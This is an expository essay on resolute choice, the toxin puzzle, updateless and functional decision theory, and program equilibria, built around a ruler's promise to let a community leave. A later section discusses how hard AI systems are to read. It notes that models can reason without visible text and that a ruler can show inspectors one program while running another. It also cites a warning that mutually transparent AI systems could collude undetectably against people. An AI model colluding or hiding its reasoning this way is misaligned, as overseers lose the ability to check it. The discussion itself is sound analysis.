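A ruler finds a rich community at its gates with loaded wagons and has never promised it anything. The ruler gets 4 by letting the community go and 6 by seizing its property, so it seizes. Separability requires a ruler that gave a guarantee ten years ago to do the same, because its options and their outcomes are the same. Without the guarantee, this second ruler would have had only 2, but that doesn't affect its choice now because it can no longer bring about that outcome. Working backward from the end of a game also depends on separability, because it treats the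 last choice as if it stood alone.

An agent that accepts separability can still care about the distant future, but it can't give any weight to having already decided. McClennen says it therefore cannot cooperate with its later self, and can only predict what that self will do and adjust to it.

McClennen considers several defences of separability. Some people argue that only an agent's present preferences can move it to act, since a past decision can't operate at a distance. He replies that an agent can now prefer to do what it earlier decided to do. Others argue that consistency requires separability, because the same options ought to produce the same choice. McClennen answers that after forty years of debate many people have the opposite intuition, so an appeal to intuition will persuade only those who already agree. A defender could still try to show that people do worse in practice if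 they reject separability, but McClennen thinks that in many situations they do worse if they accept it.

### The pragmatic argument

Decision theorists reject naive choice because naive choosers do worse by their own standards than sophisticated ones. McClennen applies the same test to sophisticated choice. Binding oneself uses up resources and freedom, and it is risky because one may be unable to undo the binding when that becomes urgent. Ulysses could face a mutiny while he is tied to the mast. A resolute Ulysses gets home without these losses and risks. Only its own way of reasoning keeps a sophisticated chooser from the same result, so McClennen concludes that it has a reason to change how it reasons.

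In the exit game, a resolute ruler keeps the 1 unit it would otherwise give up for the device. Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that McClennen wants a plan to be defensible both when the agent adopts it and when the agent acts on it. The exit guarantee meets this standard in one way, because on the day of departure a resolute ruler has 4 and can see that it would have had 3 or 2 if it had been sophisticated. But it can also see that it could now have 6.

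McClennen has to answer that 6 was never really available. In a note to *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), he accepts that an agent would most like others to trust it while it cheats, but replies that this is impossible when others can see what kind of agent it is. The 1993 argument likewise begins with ideal conditions, in which everyone is rational, everyone knows this, and each can anticipate the others' conclusions.

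The ideal conditions hide an advantage of binding devices, which is that other people can see them. Suppose a device costs c, and the community always trusts a ruler that uses it. That ruler gets 4 − c. If the community trusts a resolute ruler with probability p, the resolute ruler can expect 2 + 2p. Resolve is therefore better only if

p > 1 − c/2.

The resolute ruler needs more than an even chance of winning the community's trust if the device lowers the ruler's payoff by 1, and more than a 90 per cent chance if the device lowers it by 0.2. McClennen is right that a ruler gives up less through resolve than through binding, but a ruler that has to prove itself may do better to use the device.

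McClennen admits that real people often can't be sure enough of one another to cooperate. He discusses Plato's story of Gyges, whose ring made him invisible and helped him to seize a throne. If everyone had such a ring, all might gain by agreeing not to use it. McClennen has more trouble explaining why someone who alone has the ring should hold back when the others will go on cooperating anyway. He replies that the others can spend more on catching exploiters, cultivate a special hostility towards them, or band together and exclude them. These are all forms of external enforcement, which a ruler beyond punishment can ignore. Against such a ruler, the pragmatic argument works only if the community can see how the ruler reasons before deciding whether to invest.

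McClennen is more hopeful about constitutions, because breaches are usually visible and there is no known last round. He expects people to begin with ordinary enforcement, build a history of cooperation, and gradually give up the enforcement. He also extends Kydland and Prescott's argument by claiming that if citizens gain when officials bind themselves to a policy, they gain even more when officials carry it out without being bound. But a departure is a last round for the community that leaves, so an exit guarantee lacks one of the features that make him hopeful.

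### How resolve differs from constrained maximization

Gauthier's constrained maximizer keeps an agreement even though it would gain more by breaking it. In his 1988 paper, McClennen denies that a resolute agent acts against its preferences. Once it has adopted a plan, it prefers the act that carries the plan out, although it would still rank seizure higher if it considered the outcomes in isolation. McClennen therefore thinks it somewhat misleading to call such an agent constrained.

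On this account, the ruler at the gates does not have to struggle with itself. A critic can still ask why its preferences should follow the plan just because that would be useful. McClennen replies in 1993 that the ruler has a reason to prefer following the plan, because it understands what it would lose by reasoning separably. He sets aside agents who value keeping to plans for its own sake, since explaining their behaviour requires no new theory of rationality.

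Resolve can mean carrying out threats as well as keeping promises. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, infers that a resolute chooser "by definition keeps his promises", since a promise is one kind of earlier commitment. A threat can be another kind, and McClennen says that resolute choice supports carrying out threats even after they have failed, because a known capacity to do so makes threats more effective. He admits that this is a retreat from his earlier view.

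### The toxin puzzle

Resolve does not help a ruler that cannot form the intention in the first place. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) designed his story of the rich man and the toxin to isolate this difficulty. The rich man pays only for what you intend at midnight. His contract rules out outside incentives, such as arranging that, if you do not drink, a hitman will kill you or your fortune will go to the political party you like least. It also rules out hiring a hypnotist or arranging to forget the relevant facts. You also cannot form the intention now while planning to change your mind after midnight, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink.

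Kavka doubts that you could form the intention because he takes an intention to be a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting. The million is a reason to intend to drink but not a reason to drink. He compares intentions with beliefs, which people also cannot adopt just because they would like to have them.

If the community can read the ruler's intentions perfectly, the exit game resembles the toxin puzzle, with the community's trust in place of the million dollars and letting the community go in place of drinking the toxin. If Kavka is right, a ruler that cares only about its payoffs cannot sincerely intend to keep the guarantee, however much it would gain by intending to, so McClennen's resolute plan would not be among its options.

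McClennen defends the opposite view in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. According to Morton's (1992) review, the naive chooser's intention is in a way unreal, because the motive for it will disappear once the chooser has the reward. A sophisticated chooser may be able to form a real intention by giving something up to constrain itself. A resolute chooser simply intends to act and then does so. Morton finds the example helpful but peculiar, and regrets that McClennen says so little about the details of promise-keeping. He would prefer computer models of how agents with different strategies fare in complex and repeated games.

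Many philosophers who think you can intend to drink the toxin argue that drinking it is rational because it was rational to intend to. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, calls this arguably the most popular approach among philosophers, but rejects it. He denies, for instance, that intending to drink amounts to a promise to yourself that you are obliged to keep. The ruler, by contrast, made its promise to other people, who can refuse to release it, but this matters only if the ruler already cares about its obligations to others.

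Some people might form the intention to drink without solving the puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they may be superstitious enough to fear a jinx if they take the money and do not drink. A ruler who swears an oath before God may be credible for a similar reason. The fear acts as an internal penalty, but a ruler who lacks it can't acquire it just by seeing that it would be useful.

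### Regret and reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a weaker kind of resolve. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) argues that plans should be fairly stable because people lack the time and attention to keep starting from scratch, and because they need to predict their own actions in order to coordinate them. But he does not think an agent should carry out a plan merely because it ranked highest at the start. The worry, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) summarise it, is that this would leave the agent too little to do at the time of action, like a machine locked into its plan.

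Bratman therefore adds that you should stick with the plan if, at the end, you would be glad you did and would regret having given it up. He allows some exceptions, because regret can be misguided.

This works well for Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take one more step, although the highest settings are excruciating. He will be glad if he keeps to a plan to stop early, and is bound to regret abandoning it.

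In the toxin case, by contrast, someone who has the million and doesn't drink has nothing to regret. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, agrees with Bratman that looking back in this way provides the basis for a particularly compelling solution. The ruler is in the same position as the person with the toxin. Once the community has gone, a ruler that seized the property has 6 instead of 4 and won't wish it had kept its word, so Bratman's condition gives it no reason to let the community leave. The condition would hold the ruler to its promise only if seizure later turned out badly for the ruler, and then a far-sighted straightforward maximizer would not seize either.

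Richard Holton looks instead at how people avoid changing their minds. In the paper summaries in *Bibliography*, he defines weakness of will as revising one's intentions too readily. He cites evidence that temptation changes people's beliefs about what is best as well as their desires. He argues that a resolute person can still be rational if she does not reopen the question of what to do or what would be best. She then never forms the new belief, although she would if she reconsidered.

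This helps the ruler less than it helps someone on a diet. The ruler already knew that 6 is more than 4 when it made the promise, so it does not have to reconsider anything to learn that. It may also have a treasurer whose job is to point out such opportunities. Liberman (2016) raises a more general objection in *Reconsidering Resolutions*. Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to act and one to stand by the first. Liberman argues that the second intention is just as open to temptation as the first. A ruler tempted to seize will also be tempted to reopen the question.

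Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022), reviews these arguments and reaches a more favourable conclusion. She suggests that rational agents can resolve to cooperate and then do so. If so, paying to bind oneself may be "needlessly roundabout", and people might need to do it only to make up for an irrational lack of resolve.

Andreou also clarifies the dispute between Gauthier and his critics. One can evaluate acts and ways of deliberating either as wholes or as they proceed through time. She argues that the best act and the best way of deliberating will not conflict if one evaluates both in the same way. In the exit game, suppose the community can read the ruler. Over the whole course of events, the ruler's best act is to promise and let the community go, and the best way to deliberate is resolutely. From the day of departure onward, the best act is to seize, and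 the best way to deliberate is as a straightforward maximizer. Both views are consistent, so the ruler can't choose between them on consistency alone.

Bermúdez argues in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory* that making room for resolve creates a related tension between decision theory's role in assessing choices and its role in guiding them. An observer assessing the ruler's whole reign may approve of the resolute plan, while the ruler at the gates wants to know what to do next.

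The Stanford Encyclopedia reports wide agreement that the self-torturer should resist going further, but no such agreement that drinking the toxin is rational. The exit guarantee is closer to the toxin case. A community should therefore not assume that a ruler will keep its word just because the ruler is highly rational.

### When the ruler pleads new facts

McClennen's resolute agent sticks to its plan only if events unfold as it expected, and new information about outcomes can release it from the plan. This exception is sensible because ignoring all news would be dangerous, but it also gives a ruler a ready excuse to break a promise. By the day of departure, the community may have bought weapons or allied with a hostile neighbour. The ruler can then object that it promised to let farmers go and that the community is now a military threat.

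Some pleas of this kind fail by McClennen's own standard. The ruler gave the guarantee so that the community would prosper, and therefore neither the community's wealth nor the profit from seizing it is new information. If the ruler knew from the start that a departing community might become dangerous, the ruler took that risk into account when adopting the plan. Only a danger that the ruler had not foreseen, or had thought much less likely, should release the ruler from the guarantee.

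But the ruler is usually the judge of what it foresaw. Holton's evidence about temptation makes this more worrying, because a ruler that would profit from finding the community dangerous may sincerely come to believe that it is. Staying open to new information, as McClennen advises, exposes the ruler to this wishful thinking. The ruler could avoid this kind of error by refusing to reconsider, but then it would also ignore true warnings.

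The ruler could reduce the problem by stating the exceptions when it makes the promise. McClennen uses John Rawls's distinction between maxims and practices to explain how rules can constrain choice. A maxim summarises past experience, and people can set it aside when the reasons behind it favour a different action. People who take part in a practice give up the right to decide each case by appeal to the reasons behind its rules, although they can still change the rules by an agreed procedure. "The community may leave unless it has more than five hundred armed men" could be a rule of a practice, whereas "The community may leave unless the ruler's safety requires otherwise" leaves the whole decision to the ruler.

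No list of exceptions will cover every danger. In a paper on legal rules, Holton discusses H. L. A. Hart's claim that nobody can state all the exceptions to a rule, and develops a logical framework in which such rules can still bind. But in a legal system, a judge can decide whether an unlisted exception applies. A ruler that decides its own case can use an open list to find an exception whenever it wants one.

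Suppose one departure in ten would really be dangerous, and an exception allows the ruler to take everything. Even with an honest ruler, the community has only a 90 per cent chance of keeping its property. Investing remains worthwhile as long as the ruler falsely claims danger in no more than about 44 per cent of the other cases, since the chance of keeping the property is then at least 0.9 × 0.56, or just over one half.

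The community gains more if the exception limits what the ruler may take. Suppose the exception allows the ruler to keep only weapons, which account for 0.5 of the community's 4. The community then leaves with 3.5 even when the ruler's claim is false, still more than the 2 it would have had without investing. A ruler beyond punishment could ignore the limit, but it could no longer claim, even to itself, that it was carrying out the plan. This matters to a resolute ruler because a plan can guide it only if it can tell when it is departing from the plan.

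### Why a successor might keep the promise

A resolution gives a reason to the agent who made it, but an exit guarantee may have to outlast that agent. A successor who never adopted the plan does not show weak resolve by dropping it. Louis XIV was such a successor when he revoked the Edict of Nantes, his grandfather's grant of toleration to French Protestants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person so fragmented over time that she has no continuing concerns may be unable to avoid inconsistent choices. A line of rulers can be like such a person if each wants something different.

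McClennen's argument depends on a gain that the earlier and later selves share, but a founder and a successor may not share the gain from an exit guarantee. Suppose each would get 1 if the community did not invest. In the table, the founder collects its share before the successor takes over and decides whether to keep the guarantee. The totals are 4 if the successor keeps the guarantee and 6 if the successor breaks it, as in the exit game.

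| How the gain falls | Founder | Successor, if it keeps the guarantee | Successor, if it seizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly to the founder | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Equally to both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If most of the gain from a guarantee goes to the founder, a successor who keeps it is no better off than if it had never been made, and McClennen's argument gives the successor no reason to keep the promise. If both rulers share the gain equally, the successor is better off because the guarantee was made, and the plan is at least defensible from its point of view. A founder who wants the guarantee to last should therefore leave some of the benefit to later rulers, perhaps by collecting small annual dues instead of a large payment at the start.

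A successor who shares in the benefit still hasn't adopted the plan and would get more by seizing. McClennen's account of practices gives one reason it might follow the plan anyway. The rules in force are what count for people who take part in a practice, whether or not they would have chosen those rules. A successor who holds office under rules made by earlier rulers could therefore regard those rulers' promises as part of the office. Claiming their authority while disowning their commitments would be inconsistent, but a ruler who can't be punished may not mind that.

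As part of the plan, a resolute founder would also choose and educate a successor who is likely to keep the promise. McClennen hopes that teaching people about choice over time would make resolve more common. Even so, the risk of a broken promise accumulates with each succession, as it does with each year. If each successor has an 80 per cent chance of taking on the plan, the guarantee will probably fail within four successions.

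A successor may also feel part of a longer story. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, argues that people who commit to a course of action expect their later selves to be "swept along" by a narrative in which they take part. Hinchman is writing about individuals, but a ruler who identifies with a dynasty or a nation might continue its commitments for a similar reason. That would help the community only if, in the story, those who kept the promise are honoured and people who leave are not treated as traitors.

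Piper notes a further possibility in McClennen's 1990 book. An agent that never made a resolution can still consider what it would have resolved if it had thought about the matter earlier. A successor could ask whether it would have granted the guarantee in the founder's place. A successor that had always been hostile to the community would probably say no and feel free to seize. One that said yes would have a reason to let the community go, even though it had never adopted the plan and would now gain by breaking it.

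## Updateless reasoning and agents that can read each other

McClennen's resolute agent carries out a plan because it adopted the plan earlier. An updateless agent needs no earlier plan, because it acts on the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it is in, even if it never considered the question then. Decision theorists usually explain the idea with Derek Parfit's story of a man stranded in a desert.

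### Parfit's hitchhiker

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, quotes Parfit's original story, in which Parfit's car breaks down at midnight and only one other driver is near. He can't pay for a rescue right away, so he promises to pay a reward when they reach his home. But he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away.

In *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a stranded man is about to die of thirst. The driver who could save him is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying facial expressions. Ekman asks whether the man can honestly say that he will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine once they reach town. Both men are selfish, and Ekman does not want the trouble of going to court.

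Suppose the man reconsiders in town whether to pay. He is safe by then either way, and paying would only make him $1,000 poorer, so he would not pay. He can work this out while he is still in the desert, so he is lying if he says he will pay. The driver sees this and leaves him there.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain that both standard decision theories lead to this result. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and once the man is in town, paying has no good effects. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, but a man who already knows he is in town would learn from paying only that he had lost $1,000.

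An updateless man compares the policies of paying in town and refusing as they looked before the driver arrived. If the driver reads him correctly, he survives only by having the policy of paying. Reaching town does not change this comparison, so he pays, and he can therefore honestly say in the desert that he will.

Yudkowsky and Soares value the man's life at $1,000,000 and make the driver 99 per cent accurate, but paying is the better policy even if the driver is only slightly more accurate than chance. Let a be the probability that the driver judges the man correctly. Compared with dying, a man who will pay can expect to gain $999,000a, and a man who will not can expect to gain $1,000,000(1 − a). The first amount is larger when a is above about 50.03 per cent.

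Parfit's story concerns the man's beliefs, while Gauthier wrote about dispositions and other philosophers about intentions. Greene argues that the driver needs to read these only as clues to what the man will do. A driver who sees that the man sincerely intends to pay, but expects him to change his mind, should drive on. Likewise, McClennen's naive ruler would pass a test of its intentions even though it would not act on them.

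For the same reason, Greene separates the hitchhiker from Kavka's toxin puzzle. Kavka's rich man pays people for intending to drink the toxin, so they do best to have the intention at midnight and lose it by morning. If he paid only people he predicted would drink it, losing the intention would not help. A community that cares about its property is like the rich man in this second case, because it gains nothing from a good intention that does not last.

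### Updateless and functional decision theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, set out two versions. Let u measure how well things go for the agent, and let E be the expectation according to the agent's prior, meaning the beliefs it starts with before it observes anything. When an agent of Dai's first kind observes o, it picks the act a that maximizes

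E(u | I respond to o with a).

In 2010 Dai proposed that the agent choose all its responses together. It picks the policy π, a complete list of what to do after each possible observation, that maximizes

E(u | I follow π).

The two versions can differ when an agent has to coordinate its own decisions. Suppose a departing community must pass the ruler's guards at the city gate and again at the border, and invests only if it foresees that the ruler will let it through both. Under the first version, the ruler may believe that it would seize the community's property at the border anyway, so it has no reason to open the gate. Under the second, the ruler compares every combination of decisions at the gate and the border, and chooses to let the community through both.

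Updateless reasoning can also require an agent to pay when it has received nothing. In the counterfactual mugging problem, a being that predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it asks you for $10. If it lands tails, it gives you $100 only if you would have paid after heads. The policy of paying was worth $45 on average before the toss, so an updateless agent hands over the $10 even after learning that the coin landed heads. Under Gauthier's basic test, which compares keeping a commitment with never having made it, you could keep your money even if you had promised to pay.

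Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed functional decision theory in 2017, treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask what depends on that output. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a driver who predicts the stranded man accurately is in effect computing the same function as the man. When the man imagines refusing to pay, he should therefore also imagine that the driver foresaw the refusal.

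A functional decision theorist would ignore a mere correlation between a ruler's honesty and a community's wealth. Suppose good harvests tend to produce both. A ruler can't improve the harvest by keeping its word, so the theorist would consider only how well the community can predict the ruler.

The two theories agree about the hitchhiker, and Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of theirs that also chooses whole policies. The main difference is that Dai's theory emphasizes which beliefs to use in judging a policy, while theirs emphasizes what else to change when one imagines deciding differently. A mathematical function can't have an output other than the one it has, so an agent using their theory must reason about something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and call this gap the theory's main drawback.

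Both theories apply more widely than McClennen's. Greene points out that a resolute agent must have made a resolution. If it did not know that anyone would predict its behaviour, it had no reason to make one, and it does as badly as a straightforward maximizer. An updateless agent can still work out afterwards what the best plan would have been.

Updateless reasoning could help with successors. If the community foresaw how the founder's heir would act, and the heir shares in the gain from the community's investment, then an updateless heir has a reason to keep the guarantee even if it never adopted the founder's plan. But this reason depends on how far back the heir looks. Greene considers judging policies from the beginning of the agent's life or from the beginning of everything. An heir that was born after the community invested, and looks back only to its own birth, will treat the community's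 decision as already made and seize the property. Greene prefers the longer view because birth seems an arbitrary place to stop, but an heir that wants the property may disagree.

### The exit guarantee as a policy

When the community can read the ruler's policy perfectly, the ruler gets 4 if its policy is to keep the guarantee and 2 if its policy is to break it, because the community then does not invest. An updateless ruler therefore keeps its word even on the day of departure, when breaking it would yield 6.

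Suppose the community can only guess whether a ruler will keep the guarantee, and trusts either kind of ruler half the time. Keeping the guarantee is worth 4 to the ruler if the community trusts it and 2 if not, an average of 3. Breaking it is worth 6 with trust and 2 without, an average of 4. An updateless ruler therefore breaks the guarantee. Under its theory, it should keep promises only to those who can tell whether it will keep them.

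The table gives the ruler's expected payoff when the community has the same chance of judging either kind of ruler correctly.

| Chance that the community judges correctly | Ruler keeps the guarantee | Ruler breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 4 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Two thirds | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 4 | 2 |

The turning point of two thirds is Gauthier's translucency condition in another form. It is much higher than the driver's 50.03 per cent because the stranded man gives up $1,000 to gain $1,000,000, whereas the ruler gives up 2 to gain 2.

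An updateless ruler can also treat communities differently. Suppose half of them read rulers perfectly and the other half guess. On average, keeping every guarantee is worth 3.5 to the ruler, breaking every one is worth 3, and keeping only those made to the communities that can read the ruler is worth 4. The ruler will therefore keep only those guarantees. A community that is bad at judging rulers should therefore not be very reassured by a ruler's good record with communities that are better at it.

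The ruler may also change its estimate of the community after the community has invested. On Greene's view, the rescued man has no reason to pay if he discovers in town that the driver was only guessing. Similarly, a ruler that learned that the community's inspectors had been incompetent would have a reason to seize. As with claims that a community has become dangerous, the ruler would be judging its own case.

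Even a community that reads the ruler perfectly may not get a full guarantee, because the ruler can choose a policy with exceptions. Suppose it plans to seize the property if the harvest fails in the year of departure, which happens four times in ten. The community can then expect 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, from investing, which is more than the 2 it would get by not investing, so it invests. The ruler can expect 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6, or 4.8, which is more than the 4 it would get from an unconditional guarantee. It could keep adding exceptions until it seized the property almost half the time and the community was barely willing to invest.

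The community could prevent this if the ruler believed it would refuse to invest under any guarantee with exceptions. But the community has a credibility problem of its own, because once the ruler has settled on its policy, the community gets 2.4 by accepting it and 2 by refusing.

### Programs that read each other

One player can, in principle, read another perfectly if both are computer programs. Game theorists have studied this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but each gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect.

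In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) discusses the simplest example, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

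This kind of cooperation breaks down easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes, for example, that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes the original defect against it.

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb shows that two FairBots will find these proofs about each other and so cooperate. This isn't obvious, because whether each one cooperates depends on whether the other does.

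Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If C is provable, each program will find that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes C true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this statement, "if C is provable, then C is true". By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove that statement, they also prove C. So a proof of C exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

This works even if the two FairBots are in different programming languages. As long as the axioms prove only true statements about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows that two FairBots form an equilibrium. A player who replaced FairBot with a program that defects would get 1 instead of 2.

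The original FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a version by Andrew Critch that considers only proofs up to a certain length. Two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough, but the required limit is still an open problem. Other researchers avoid proofs and have each program run the other's code to see what it does. Each program occasionally acts without running a simulation, so that the two don't simulate each other forever.

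In the exit game the ruler moves second, so it could use a program whose only rule is to let the community leave if the community has invested. The community would only have to read the program and confirm that it will follow this rule. The two would not have to predict each other, so Löb's theorem is unnecessary.

But a ruler that can read the community might prefer a different program. Barasz and colleagues think FairBot wastes an opportunity by cooperating with programs that cooperate with everyone, so they designed PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but takes advantage of unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of them by comparing them to the common cold virus, which could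 mutate into something that put you in hospital. Nobody would infect their friends to reward the virus for staying mild.

A community that would invest under any ruler is in the same position as the virus. PrudentBot would seize its property, much as an updateless ruler would, because the community's trust did not depend on how the ruler would behave. The community is protected only if it would have withheld investment from a dishonest ruler and the ruler knows this.

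### Why a weaker party may be unable to read the ruler

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They answer, "In a word, no, not yet." Their main reservation is that the results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code. They add that the proofs might take impossibly long to compute, and they don't think the results apply in any straightforward way to people or governments.

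The reliable exchange is especially doubtful between a ruler and its subjects. Because the ruler owns the machines, it can show inspectors one program and run another, or replace the program after the community has invested. It can also learn much about the community from spies and official records, while the community sees only what the ruler allows. The ruler then knows enough to act like PrudentBot, but the community knows too little to act like FairBot.

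Current AI systems are also hard to read, even for people with full access to them. Levine explains that engineers can often follow a system's thinking only by reading the text it writes while it reasons, and that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that humans could ever read an advanced AI well enough to rely on its promises. Human rulers are no easier to read reliably. Levine notes that people judge one another's intentions from voices, faces and body language, and also rely on contracts, treaties and audits.

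A community doesn't need proof, however, since investing makes sense once the chance that the ruler will keep its word reaches one half. Levine describes a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to statements that a program has not yet proved or disproved, such as the claim that another program will cooperate. A community with limited computing power might use a method like this to reach a useful estimate of what an AI enforcer would do.

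Even a useful estimate can mislead the community if the ruler is updateless. Suppose half of all rulers always keep their promises, and the community is right about a ruler 60 per cent of the time. If a ruler drawn at random from this population looks honest, there is a 60 per cent chance that it is, so the community should invest. But an updateless ruler that knows how accurate the community is will get 3.6 by breaking its word and 3.2 by keeping it, so the community would be wrong to trust it.

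If machines can read each other but people can't read them, the community might even be worse off. Levine warns that AI systems that are transparent to one another might collude against the people they serve, in ways people could neither match nor detect. Two neighbouring rulers with such systems could make a reliable agreement that each will return any community that leaves the other, while neither could give those communities a guarantee they had reason to believe.

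### Paying when nothing depends on it

Many philosophers reject the idea that you should pay once the driver has already rescued you. William MacAskill illustrates the objection with an example in which you must take one of two boxes and can see what is in them. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. Taking the right box costs a little money. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that you would take the right one. It would have put no bomb there if it had predicted that you would take the left box. It errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions.

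Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box. Before the prediction, this was the better policy because it would almost certainly save you the small cost. But now you can see the bomb in the left box, and the predictor will never learn what you do. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, calls this sort of advice insane. A ruler could object similarly to honoring the exit guarantee once the community has invested.

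Yudkowsky and Soares defend their view with a less painful example that uses two transparent boxes. The first holds $1,000, and a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second only if it predicts that the person will leave the $1,000 behind. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself in advance to leaving the $1,000, it should also be rational to leave it without being bound. They add that people who would take the $1,000 hardly ever find the second box full. In their view, we should judge a decision theory by how well its followers do.

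Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor is rewarding irrational people. Greene answers that predictors of this kind don't care how anyone reasons. The driver leaves behind only those who won't pay, so he would rescue a causal decision theorist who would pay in town to avoid severe guilt.

Greene's answer shows that the driver does not reward bad reasoning as such, but it doesn't show that a man who refuses to pay in town is making a mistake. It therefore leaves open the dispute between Gauthier and Parfit about whether to judge a choice from the start of a plan or from the present.

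Some defenders avoid this dispute by treating updateless reasoning only as advice about what to commit oneself to, leaving open whether carrying out the commitment is rational at the time. If an agent can make one general commitment to do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do, it will behave just as an updateless agent does. The community would then need to know whether the ruler has made this commitment and can keep it.

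One can also refuse the bomb in MacAskill's example and still accept the exit guarantee. A person whose policy is to take the left box sees a bomb there only because the predictor made a mistake, and so gets nothing from the policy except a painful death. By the time the community wants to leave, a ruler has already gained from being the kind of ruler that keeps its word. Gauthier's test therefore supports letting the community go but not taking the bomb. This makes the bomb a stronger objection to updateless reasoning in general than to keeping this kind of promise.

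### Relying on a poor prior

Martín Soto, who works on updateless reasoning, raises a different objection. An updateless agent judges every policy by its prior, but the world is complicated, so any prior will leave out a great deal, especially about how other agents will behave. Soto thinks an agent would have to make its commitments long before it knew enough to be confident about them.

Suppose a ruler starts with a firm belief that communities never find out anything about their rulers and invest only on a whim. Breaking guarantees then looks like the best policy. Over the years, honest rulers nearby attract investment and this ruler does not. An agent with more open-minded beliefs would infer that honesty attracts investment. But a ruler whose prior treats every such pattern as a coincidence will go on breaking promises and losing investment.

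A defender can reply that an updateless agent does use evidence, because its policy can include different responses to different observations. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a variation on counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and you see some practice tosses before the one that counts.

If the predictor bases its reward on what you would do after seeing those practice tosses, an updateless agent uses them to estimate the coin's bias and pays the $10 only if the chance of heads appears to be less than 10/11. If the predictor instead bases its reward on how likely you are to pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen, an updateless agent ignores them and pays. Demski and colleagues conclude that such an agent learns in the ordinary way unless it thinks it has a good reason not to. Such a ruler could therefore learn about harvests and neighbouring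 armies like anyone else, and would disregard news only if a policy of acting on it would have reduced trust in the ruler.

That is a good answer for an agent with a reasonable prior and unlimited time to think. Demski and colleagues accept that real agents have neither. The early beliefs of an agent with limited computing power can be almost anything, so its early judgements about what to commit to are more or less arbitrary. They would like such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that would benefit it, but they don't yet know how to make it do so. Soto's objection therefore still applies to any updateless ruler or AI enforcer that someone might build.

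The community also wants the ruler to correct bad beliefs, such as the belief that promises never bring any benefit. But a ruler that is free to replace its starting point may eventually choose one from which the guarantee no longer looks worthwhile.

### Whether an agent would keep its decision rule

Even if an updateless ruler would keep the guarantee today, the community needs it to reason the same way on the day of departure. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that causal decision theory advises its followers to adopt a different rule for future predictions, but to keep using the old one where the prediction has already been made. A ruler that followed this advice might become trustworthy towards new communities and still seize the property of one that had already invested.

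Demski and colleagues study when an updateless agent would have no such reason to change. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to alter it over time. In their model, some acts are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond in a particular way to some later observation. Each self-modification has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, as when a robot pretends to rewire itself.

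Their first theorem concerns the version of Dai's theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once. They assume fairness, meaning that the agent's expected payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart in which the agent behaves the same way without modifying itself. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

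Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no real agent could work out its whole policy in a single calculation. Their second theorem covers an agent that chooses one response at a time. It assumes that the agent never gets stuck with responses that are individually sensible but bad in combination, like those of the ruler at the gate and the border. They object that this comes close to assuming what they wanted to prove, that the agent trusts itself.

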